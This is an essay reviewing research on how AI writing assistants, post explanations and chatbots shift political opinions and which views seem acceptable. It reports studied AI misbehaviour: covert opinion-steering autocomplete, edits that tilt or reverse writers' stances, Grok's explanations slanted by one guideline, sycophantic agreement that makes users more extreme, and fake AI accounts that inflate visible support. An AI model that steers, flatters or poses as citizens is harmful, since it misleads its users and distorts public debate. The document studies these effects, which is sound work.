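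Several of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Another group wrote without help, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before starting.

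On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. That result is less certain, because people who chose to ignore the assistant may have differed from the control group to begin with.

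The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made liberal or conservative suggestions, depending on the topic. Users' opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some users about the bias beforehand and told others straight after they finished writing, but neither affected the shift in opinion. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

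Half a point is a big effect for a tool that never openly argues. In the basic income experiment, a whole conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The topics were different, though, and the assistant's effect may fade as the effects of persuasive conversations do. Nobody has followed its users over time to find out.

It isn't clear why writing with the assistant changes people's opinions more than reading its arguments does. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or have the AI's arguments fresh in their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an AI judge and expand on the ideas it offers instead of searching their memories for their own. If this explains the effect, even a user who rejects every suggestion has spent the session thinking about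 the assistant's points rather than their own.

### Edits that lean one way

These assistants were instructed to take a side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) instead tested models instructed to keep the user's voice and meaning. They had nine models turn human-written, single-sentence arguments into social media posts and "improve" human-written Twitter posts, across 13 contested topics.

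The researchers built classifiers that scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and measured the bias of an edit as the score afterwards minus the score before. Where they had enough posts, they used equal numbers for and against each topic. They found that scores across whole topics moved in one direction. If the models had only made everyone's argument clearer, posts on both sides should have moved towards the extremes and the average should have changed little. Most models pushed posts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty, according to The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026).

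Edits that reversed the writer's stance were surprisingly common, but the main analysis left them out on the assumption that nobody would post them. The table shows how often these edits happened with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
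|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Some of these reversals are probably measurement errors, because the classifiers were right about only 87% to 90% of the human-written texts. Others look like misunderstandings. One sarcastic post pretended to be alarmed about ice cracking in summer and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but a model rewrote it as a sincere warning about the Arctic. A writer would notice that change, but might not notice an edit that kept their position but made it sound stronger or weaker than it was.

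A model's stated opinions are only a rough guide to how it edits. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinions and the slant of edits was 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed positive opinions but tended to edit posts against it. A company's model could therefore do well on the tests of slant that most researchers use, and the company could still be selling a biased editing tool.

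It could also change the bias by adding one sentence to the model's instructions. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a line saying that Gemma supported conservative views, the model pushed less in favour of abortion, and with stronger wording it pushed against it.

### How a small bias could grow

Readers who see edited posts may adjust their own opinions and then write posts of their own, which the AI edits in turn. To study this loop, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In its simplest form, opinions change from one round to the next like this:

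*x*(*t* + 1) = λ*x*(0) + (1 − λ)*W* *f*(*x*(*t*))

- *x*(*t*) lists everyone's opinions in round *t*, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and *x*(0) lists the opinions they started with.
- λ is stubbornness, the weight that people keep on their starting opinion. It lies between 0 and 1.
- *W* records who listens to whom. Each row divides one person's attention among their contacts, in shares that add up to 1.
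- *f* is the change that the AI makes to an opinion on its way from the writer to the reader.

For the mathematical analysis, *f* takes a simple form:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

Here ν is the position that the AI treats as neutral. The AI leaves a post that already expresses ν unchanged and moves every other post towards ν. The number *m*, also between 0 and 1, is the weight the AI leaves on the writer's own opinion, so a lower *m* means heavier editing. The result is the same as if everyone had an extra contact whose opinion is always ν.

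Suppose that *m* is 0.9, ν is 0.8 and the average opinion is 0.5. One round of editing makes the average post read as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, so the one-off bias is 0.03. If λ is 0.3, readers give their starting opinions a weight of 0.3 and the posts they see a weight of 0.7, so their average opinion becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. In the next round, the AI edits posts by people whose opinions are already slightly closer to ν, and the average rises to 0.534. It eventually settles at about 0.557.

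Opinions have settled when another round leaves the average unchanged. Writing *a* for that final average and *a*₀ for the starting one,

*a* = λ*a*₀ + (1 − λ)(*ma* + (1 − *m*)ν)

Solving for *a* shows that the long-run shift, *a* − *a*₀, is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.057 |
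| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.142 |

The network dampens the bias when people are very stubborn. It amplifies the bias only when *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in this example means a stubbornness below about 0.47. The formula also requires that everyone is equally stubborn, that the AI edits every post, and that the attention each person gives and the attention each person receives both add up to 1. No real platform meets the last condition, because some accounts have millions of followers.

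The average can never move past ν, so in this example the shift can't exceed 0.3 however long the process runs. A large multiplier can therefore seem more alarming than it should. Lighter editing allows a larger multiplier, but the one-off bias being multiplied is smaller.

### Which opinions readers would still see

The formula also implies that editing narrows the range of opinion that readers see. It compresses the whole scale into a range of width *m*, and the side further from ν loses more. With *m* at 0.9 and ν at 0.8, a writer at 0 appears at 0.08 and a writer at 1 appears at 0.98. If *m* were 0.6 with the same ν, nobody would appear below 0.32. People firmly against the proposal would still be posting, but their readers would see no firmly opposed posts. This follows from the algebra, and no one has observed it on a platform.

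Someone at 0.05 would find nobody else with their view and might conclude that it was no longer respectable. Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence starts the same way, although here nobody would have stopped speaking.

Readers would also see the wrong average. In the worked example with λ at 0.3, people's real opinions settle at an average of 0.557, but their posts average 0.581. Even if everyone were completely stubborn and never changed their opinion, the posts would average 0.53 instead of 0.5. An opinion poll would show no change in that case, and only asking people what they think others believe could reveal the effect.

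The best evidence on what readers see doesn't fit well with the idea that AI narrows the range of opinions people express. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals such as compulsory Covid vaccination. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a second version from either the writer's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the writer could edit it. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and slightly less open to changing their minds.

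Yet the AI-assisted paragraphs also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. Both effects are possible because the AI changed some writers much more than others. People whose own writing sounded unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained fewer than 3. So hesitant opinions, rather than extreme ones, may become less visible. That would harm deliberation in a different way, because people are more likely to reconsider their views when others in the discussion admit doubts.

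The paragraphs also sounded friendlier and less angry. This might make arguments between opponents easier to bear, but readers can judge from anger how much an issue matters to someone. A complaint about a closed hospital could keep its position on the scale from 0 to 1 and still lose most of its force. A model that puts every opinion on a single line can't represent this loss.

### From the formula to a real network

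Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks from Twitter (about 81,000 users), Facebook and Google Plus. They replaced the straight-line formula for *f* with curves fitted to Gemma's edits and gave only some users the AI. On abortion, when 60% of users edited their posts with it, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when the public was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

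The figure of 8.9 is the highest from a range of settings. The simulation uses equations to represent people, who have no other source of news and take every post at face value. Real readers might discount a post if they suspect that AI has polished it. The simulations also used Gemma, which reversed far more posts than the proprietary model on most topics, so they may overstate the effect of a paid tool.

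In the main simulations, the same people used the AI throughout, however their opinions changed. In an extension, people used the AI less as their views grew stronger, and became less stubborn as their contacts' posts moved away from their original view. The average opinion moved further towards the AI's side when strong views reduced AI use more, and less far when stubbornness weakened more easily. This is odd, because in the main results more AI use and less stubbornness both produced bigger shifts. The extension therefore doesn't settle how much the main results depend on keeping AI use and stubbornness fixed.

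The assumption that people accept the edits has more support. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. They had already written their own version, so they weren't just saving effort. Over half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better, even though most writers disliked the idea of an AI making them seem more extreme.

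In a second study, a pop-up message warned some writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but they edited no more than the other writers did. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect either. The researchers then had the model write several versions and picked the one that a trained program judged closest to the writer's stance. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%, apparently because the more faithful versions also sounded less clear and less confident. A company that fixed the distortion might therefore lose customers.

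People may take more care over a letter to their employer or a speech to parliament than over a paragraph for a paid study. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language* describes a trial with 50 people in which a group of users said their AI-assisted essays were less creative and not in their own voice. But if people submit such essays anyway, their readers still see the AI's version.

Companies can also withdraw these tools. LinkedIn offered AI rewriting of posts for more than two years and dropped the feature in 2026, so estimates of the share of AI-edited posts on a platform could soon be out of date.

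### Drafts for the Swedish election

If every writing tool leaned the same way, a single value of ν would describe them all. But if half of an otherwise similar public used a tool with ν at 0.8 and the other half used one with ν at 0.2, with equally heavy editing, the effects would cancel out and leave an average of 0.5 unchanged. How far popular models agree therefore matters as much as how far each one leans.

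For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in the weeks before Sweden's parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. They combined 107 proposals, mostly from the online quizzes that match Swedish voters to parties, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a letter to an editor or an Instagram caption. They wrote each request in three versions, which named the proposal without judging it, called it a good idea or called it a bad one. The models produced 148,302 responses.

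The six models mostly took the side the request specified. They wrote against a proposal at least 97% of the time when asked to, and in favour between 83% and 93% of the time. Outright refusals made up 0.9% of usable responses. A user who already knows what they want to say can therefore usually get it from any of the models, so a model's slant can influence the text more when the user doesn't specify a side.

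In those open cases, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral gave similar answers. OpenAI's model differed from them by writing mostly balanced or ambivalent text on 77 of the 107 proposals, and Grok differed on migration, crime and gender. The table gives average positions on a scale from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (in favour).

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in health care and schools must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
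| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

The other five models averaged above zero both for introducing a third legal gender and for repealing the gender recognition law, which few Swedish voters would want together. This is probably because of how the requests were worded. The researchers' example of a neutral request asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already takes a side. No model wrote mostly against any proposal in response to these supposedly neutral requests. Since all six models received the same requests, the differences between them are more reliable than their measured positions.

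The drafts from all six models were closest to the positions of the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The measure can also make a politically neutral model look closer to some parties than others. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would depend only on how strongly that party had answered the quizzes, and it would look closer to parties with milder answers.

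Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, sorted the responses by stance, and Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking its classifications against human judgments. They also studied no voters, so their results describe the drafts that Swedes could have got in August 2026 but don't show that anyone's sense of acceptable opinion changed before the vote.

### Similar and mixed groups

The same AI may affect some groups more than others. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) used language models as both the people and the AI adviser in 50,000 simulated group discussions. The discussions covered 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents may genetically modify their unborn children. Over seven rounds, each simulated person exchanged a rating and a short reason with a contact and, in most versions, with the adviser. The adviser gave its own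 ratings and reasons but did not edit anyone else's words.

The researchers compared final average ratings, on a five-point scale, with those from discussions that had no AI. An AI adviser told to be neutral made a difference of 0.069 in mixed groups and 0.123 in groups of similar people. The researchers suggest that similar people push one another away from the middle and that a neutral adviser pulls them back. An adviser told to disagree made about the same difference in both kinds of group (0.123 and 0.128). In mixed groups, its effect rose to 0.211 when it had a profile of the person it was talking to.

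The editing formula makes the first of these results less surprising. Its one-off bias is (1 − *m*)(ν − *a*₀), which depends on how far the group starts from the AI's neutral point. If ν is in the middle, at 0.5, a group that averages 0.5 doesn't move, but a group that averages 0.9 moves by −0.04 when *m* is 0.9. An AI that treats both groups identically can therefore have a one-sided effect on a community that isn't evenly divided, and the community's members might reasonably see that as bias.

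The effects were small, the largest of those above being about a fifth of a point, and they came from language models imitating people. The instructions telling advisers to be neutral, agree or disagree were also more explicit than anything most users would encounter. Grisold and Schneider present their conclusions as hypotheses for later studies to test on humans.

### When the AI explains someone else's post

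An AI can also change how people read a post without changing its text. On X, a button labelled "Explain this post" asks Grok for background. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok's explanations on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They used X's published instructions for the feature and ran each post five times. Grok returned three claims per run, for a total of 1,170, and another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

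For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's stance, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the stance and only 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to 38.

That gap alone could reflect differences between the posts. For example, the pro-life ones may have made claims that were easier to support. To test this, the researchers removed each of the four guidelines in X's instructions in turn and generated new explanations of the same posts. One guideline calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetically frank). Including it raised the gap by about 20 points, and without it there was no statistically significant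 bias. Because the posts didn't change, this comparison is much stronger evidence of bias than the original gap.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion or favour a party. Whoever wrote it may not have foreseen its effect on this topic, and it could push in a different direction on other topics. The audit covered a single issue, used posts from 2016, ran through xAI's developer interface and didn't test any readers. Unlike the reader of an edited post, someone who presses the button can still see the original words and knows the explanation comes from Grok, which may make the explanation easier to resist.

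An AI's explanation of a political post could directly affect which opinions seem acceptable. If Grok adds scientific-sounding support to one side's posts and neutral background to the other's, readers may start to think the first side has the more serious case.

European law barely regulates any of these features, according to Tsirtsis and colleagues. The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence voting, and a tool for polishing posts is not intended for that. The Act requires AI-generated text to be labelled only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to civic discourse, but a court might not count a slight tilt in people's posts as such a risk. The researchers could trace Grok's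 bias to one guideline because X had chosen to publish Grok's instructions. They think it is unclear whether the AI Act requires developers to test for this kind of bias or to disclose what they find.

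## Whether chatbots draw users to the centre or confirm what they already think

A biased editing tool pushes everyone's posts in the same direction, but a chatbot can also adjust its answers to the person using it. Some researchers predict that chatbots will pull everyone towards similar, moderate views, while others expect chatbots to agree with each user.

If chatbots keep telling all users that sensible people favour the middle, positions at both ends could become less acceptable and the Overton window would narrow. If they instead tell each user that their own view is the reasonable one, groups could come to disagree about which opinions are acceptable to express, and the window would split.

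A change in opinion does not automatically lead to either consequence. Studies so far have measured opinions, confidence or the text itself, but not which positions people find acceptable.

### The case for convergence

In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models a "technocratising force". Williams thinks that social media took influence away from experts and that chatbots are giving it back.

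For the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested whether chatbots draw users to the centre. He used American survey data to create simulated users, which are language models playing people with particular political views, and had them discuss a range of political subjects with the leading chatbots. All the chatbots nudged the simulated users away from the most extreme positions. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right, so Grok moved most users to the right but hard-line conservatives to the left. Burn-Murdoch reports that this held even when the chatbots had information about a user's politics.

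A week later UnHerd (2026) published a critique by James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist. His main objection is that simulated users are not people, so nobody's mind changed. By his account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average:

final opinion = 0.8 × user's starting opinion + 0.2 × opinion in the chatbot's reply

On a scale from 0 to 100, a user who starts at 90 and gets a reply at 60 would end at 84 if the reply has a weight of 20%. Rosen-Birch is right that this weight is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch cited the large British persuasion experiments to support it, but the chatbots in those experiments had instructions to persuade. However, the weight affects only the size of the shift, so with a weight of 5% the same user would still move towards the centre, to 88.5.

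The averaging is a bigger problem, because an average always lies between the two numbers that go into it. If the chatbot agrees completely with a user at 90, the user stays at 90 and can't reach 95. The method therefore can't detect a chatbot that makes people more extreme by agreeing with them. It shows that chatbots' replies are usually more moderate than hard-liners' views, but not how hard-liners respond to them.

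Rosen-Birch's further complaint that the analysis ignored sycophancy is unfair, because Burn-Murdoch tested chatbots that knew the user's politics. But under this formula, even a chatbot that agreed completely with a user could only leave the user's views unchanged.

### Experiments with real people

The best test on real people found no convergence. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six popular models, which had no instruction to persuade. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic, such as taxes, climate or voting rules, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers compared the results with four deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens read balanced briefings, discussed the issues in small groups and questioned competing experts.

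Average opinion tended to move in the same direction in the polls and the chatbot conversations, but the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed only in the polls, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, it had grown by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Average opinion can shift without changing the gap if Democrats and Republicans increase their support for a proposal by the same amount.

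The overall spread of opinion (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations. The rise is weak evidence of polarisation because it did not differ significantly from the change among people who had talked about travel (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter users more than a political opponent would in person, but they did not test this.

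*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* offers some support for a milder kind of convergence. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration, while a comparison group had a non-political conversation. The political conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, and GPT-4 failed to strengthen attitudes. But people who become less confident do not necessarily become more moderate, since someone could still want to close the border completely while feeling less sure about it.

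### Chatbots that agree with their users

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with a chatbot that validated people's political views made them more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect. The three experiments involved 3,285 people. The topics included gun rights and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*.

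The finding on certainty conflicts with the finding that GPT-4 did not strengthen anyone's views. The two studies used different issues and models, and their instructions may have produced different kinds of support. Researchers would have to run both designs side by side to find out which difference matters.

Rathje and colleagues also found that two parts of sycophancy had different effects. One-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds, a chatbot stripped of validation could still make users more extreme by selecting facts that suited them. A company could also keep the friendly tone and have the chatbot give both sides.

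Users may not push companies to do this. People in the experiments preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased. If a test asks the public which chatbot seems most neutral, a chatbot could therefore score well by agreeing with everyone. Mistaking agreement for neutrality matters because, in the economic model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, users who don't know that the AI tilts its advice take its agreement as information about the world. Users who do know can correct for the tilt, though they still learn less from the advice.

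Ordinary chatbots also seem to agree with users often. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a Reddit user who asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish in a park that had no bins. The models endorsed the actions of posters like this one in 51% of cases. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The experiments dealt with personal conflicts, so they don't show that people also become less willing to concede a political argument.

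*AI Pandering* (2026), by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, tested political sycophancy by having DeepSeek play five political characters, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the character. They accommodated the most extreme characters the most.

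These users were also simulated, and they were instructed to win the chatbot over, which few people set out to do. Still, the result shows that a persistent user can shift a chatbot towards their own views, a possibility missing from Burn-Murdoch's case for convergence, which assumes that users move towards the chatbot. The people who, on his account, most need a moderating influence may therefore be the least likely to get one.

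### Unequal agreement

Sycophancy and political slant are hard to separate. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that part of the left-wing slant in models' questionnaire answers comes from models guessing what the person asking wants to hear. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which models gave less liberal answers to users who said they were conservative.

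But models may not accommodate everyone equally. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org as conversations with four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They also ran nearly 150,000 conversations with simulated users, some of whom had to defend a position their side would normally oppose. The table shows how often the model had accepted or amplified the user's argument by the fifth exchange.

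| Conversation | Left-wing user | Radical-right user |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from real debates | 39.0% | 3.3% |
| Simulated user defending a progressive position | 80.1% | 45.9% |
| Simulated user defending a conservative position | 37.0% | 10.8% |

The first row is the least certain, because few of the real debates lasted five exchanges and the two groups defended different positions. The other rows compare users defending the same position, and the gap remains. But the models were given only the users' reasons, not their political labels. A left-wing user might oppose a tax because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state takes too much. The models may therefore have been responding to the reasons, and some radical-right reasons may have been harder to accept in any case.

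The gap also depends on training. After further training on Wikipedia articles, the smallest model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. After training on articles about the same topics from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia run by xAI, it was 1.2 points less likely to adopt the left-wing user's argument.

This study didn't test whether commercial chatbots behave like the untrained versions. If they do, each prediction could be right about different people. Left-wing users would mostly hear agreement, while right-wing users would meet resistance. The range of acceptable opinion would then shift left instead of narrowing evenly or splitting.

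### Reddit after the release of ChatGPT

Private conversations can affect the window only if people later say something different in public. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for such a change on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments and scored each from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), according to whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for instance, and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. They then calculated

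effect = (change after 30 November 2022) − (change after 30 November 2021)

Subtracting the previous year's change, to remove any shift that happens every winter, leaves a shift of 0.003 to the left in liberals' comments and 0.003 to the right in conservatives' comments. The researchers equate a shift of this size with moving a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, because scores on this scale are tightly bunched. Comments also became slightly less toxic and hostile. The researchers call this a fall in "affective polarization", or dislike between the two sides, but they measured language, not feelings.

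Their explanation is sycophancy. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. This made replies to opponents milder and replies to allies more partisan, and the second effect was stronger.

The design has serious weaknesses. Every forum user gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so the study can't separate its effect from anything else that differed between the two winters. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false launch dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no similar polarisation. These tests make the November midterm elections a less likely cause, but they can't rule out later events, such as the Republicans' fight over the Speaker of the House in January 2023. The shift also began immediately after the launch, when few people can have been using ChatGPT to write Reddit comments.

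The evidence that AI wrote the comments is weaker still. Wang and colleagues classed comments as AI-assisted if a detection program rated them among the 30% least likely to be human. But the program gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, even though three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed. They reply that random errors average out over millions of comments. Averaging wouldn't correct the errors if the program consistently mistook a certain kind of human writing, such as long or formal comments, for AI.

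The echoing might not even indicate agreement. Someone who replies to a post about "voter ID laws" will probably repeat the phrase, which will make their comment look more conservative even if they oppose such laws.

The improvement in tone was clearest among frequent commenters, who showed little sign of using AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms and that humans adapted. If so, this would be a rare example of AI changing how people think they may speak in public. But an outside event that calmed everyone down would produce the same pattern, so the study is poor evidence that ChatGPT caused the change, though it is good evidence that the forum changed.

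### Is moderation a good thing?

The best argument for drawing users to the centre is that it could correct a distorted picture of public opinion. Burn-Murdoch's earlier analysis found that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. Readers may therefore think extreme views are more common than they are, and people with ordinary views may keep quiet. A chatbot that gave a more accurate picture could make it easier for them to speak. Citizens also need some shared facts before they can usefully argue about what to do. On a question like whether a vaccine is safe, experts know more than the public, and a wider range of answers probably helps no one.

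Williams links this hope to a century-old proposal by the journalist Walter Lippmann. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, he compares chatbots with Lippmann's "intelligence bureaus", in which experts would assemble facts for citizens and officials. The article calls Lippmann's vision elitist, and critics say the same of chatbots. Nama (2026) argues in *The myth of digital neutrality* that social media gave a voice to people who had never had one, and that AI is concentrating power again.

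The strongest case against moderation is that many political questions have no expert answer. An economist can estimate how much a wealth tax would raise, but not how much inequality is fair. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* cites Stanford researchers who point out that moderate positions are political perspectives too. A chatbot that treats the midpoint as neutral therefore favours views that are already widely accepted. If chatbots had existed in 1880, a moderate one would probably have advised patience on votes for women. Dissenters also need more than a fair hearing in each conversation. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on deliberation and should ask how AI affects the lasting groups through which citizens act together.

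These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about what people believe and the other about which views they consider acceptable. A chatbot can report that nearly all economists reject a policy and still explain the policy in terms its supporters would recognise. Users might then converge on the facts without coming to see the dissenters' views as unacceptable. Current models are better at reporting expert agreement than at explaining dissenting views, given that their answers covered only about 39% of the public's views in a test by Poole-Dayan and her co-authors.

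### If people choose chatbots by party

Convergence would also be less likely if Democrats and Republicans used different chatbots, and some chatbots are already aimed at one side. Brookings tested Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, which rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But making a chatbot consistently partisan can be hard. Arya changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them. Truth Social's chatbot cited conservative outlets but still scored as left-leaning on two political quizzes.

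So far the public has not divided in this way. The Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44% of American adults had used ChatGPT by February 2026 and only 8% had used Grok. A survey by the market research company EMI, *From “I’ve Heard of That” to “I Use It”*, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. Campaign staff are more divided. In a survey described in *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, Democrats favoured Claude, Republicans favoured ChatGPT, and almost all the Grok users were Republicans. Opinions of the companies are also becoming more partisan. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher.

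Burn-Murdoch's averaging formula gives a rough idea of what sorting would do. Suppose Democrats average 30 on some scale, Republicans average 70, and everyone moves a fifth of the way towards their chatbot's position.

| Chatbots | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using any | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Everyone uses one at 50 | 34 | 66 | 32 |
| Separate ones at 40 and 60 | 32 | 68 | 36 |
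| Separate ones at 10 and 90 | 26 | 74 | 48 |

Separate chatbots would slow convergence but widen the gap only if they were more extreme than their users. A centre-left ChatGPT and a centre-right Grok would resemble the third row. Two chatbots like Arya, one for each party, would resemble the last row. The calculation leaves out Rathje and colleagues' finding that agreement alone makes people more extreme.

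Distrust could limit a chatbot's influence even if everyone kept using the same one. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read a short message claiming that it was biased against their party. Politicians who attack a chatbot as partisan may therefore make their supporters less susceptible to its slant, but also less likely to accept its corrections.

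If a chatbot were sycophantic enough, supporters of different parties wouldn't need to choose different chatbots, because the same one could give each side the answers it wanted. This would also be harder to notice than the slant of partisan television, because a Democrat can watch Fox News to find out what Republicans are hearing but can't read their conversations with ChatGPT.

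## AI-generated majorities and AI agents in group discussion

People who talk to a chatbot know its opinion isn't another citizen's. But an AI-run account that passes for a retired teacher can change a reader's impression of what the public thinks. Such accounts might change what people are willing to do in public, as the election news did in the Pittsburgh experiment, and a single operator can run many of them.

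### Many readers, few commenters

Many people on social media read without posting, so visible opinion can differ from real opinion, as *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) points out. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) describes a "majority illusion", in which an opinion seems more common than it is, often because highly visible users hold it. *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* (Dolan, 2019) describes research in which blog comments affected how much agreement readers thought there was about climate change.

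Suppose that *h* real people comment on a proposal, a share *s* of them support it, and an operator adds *b* fake supporters. Then

visible support = (*sh* + *b*) ÷ (*h* + *b*)

If 60 of 200 real commenters are in favour, 80 fake accounts raise visible support from 30% to 50%. The number of accounts an operator needs depends on how many people comment, however many others read the thread. With 20,000 readers, 80 accounts would equal 0.4% of the audience. In Granovetter's threshold model, a false impression like this could lead many real people to speak up or have no effect.

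### The argument about swarms

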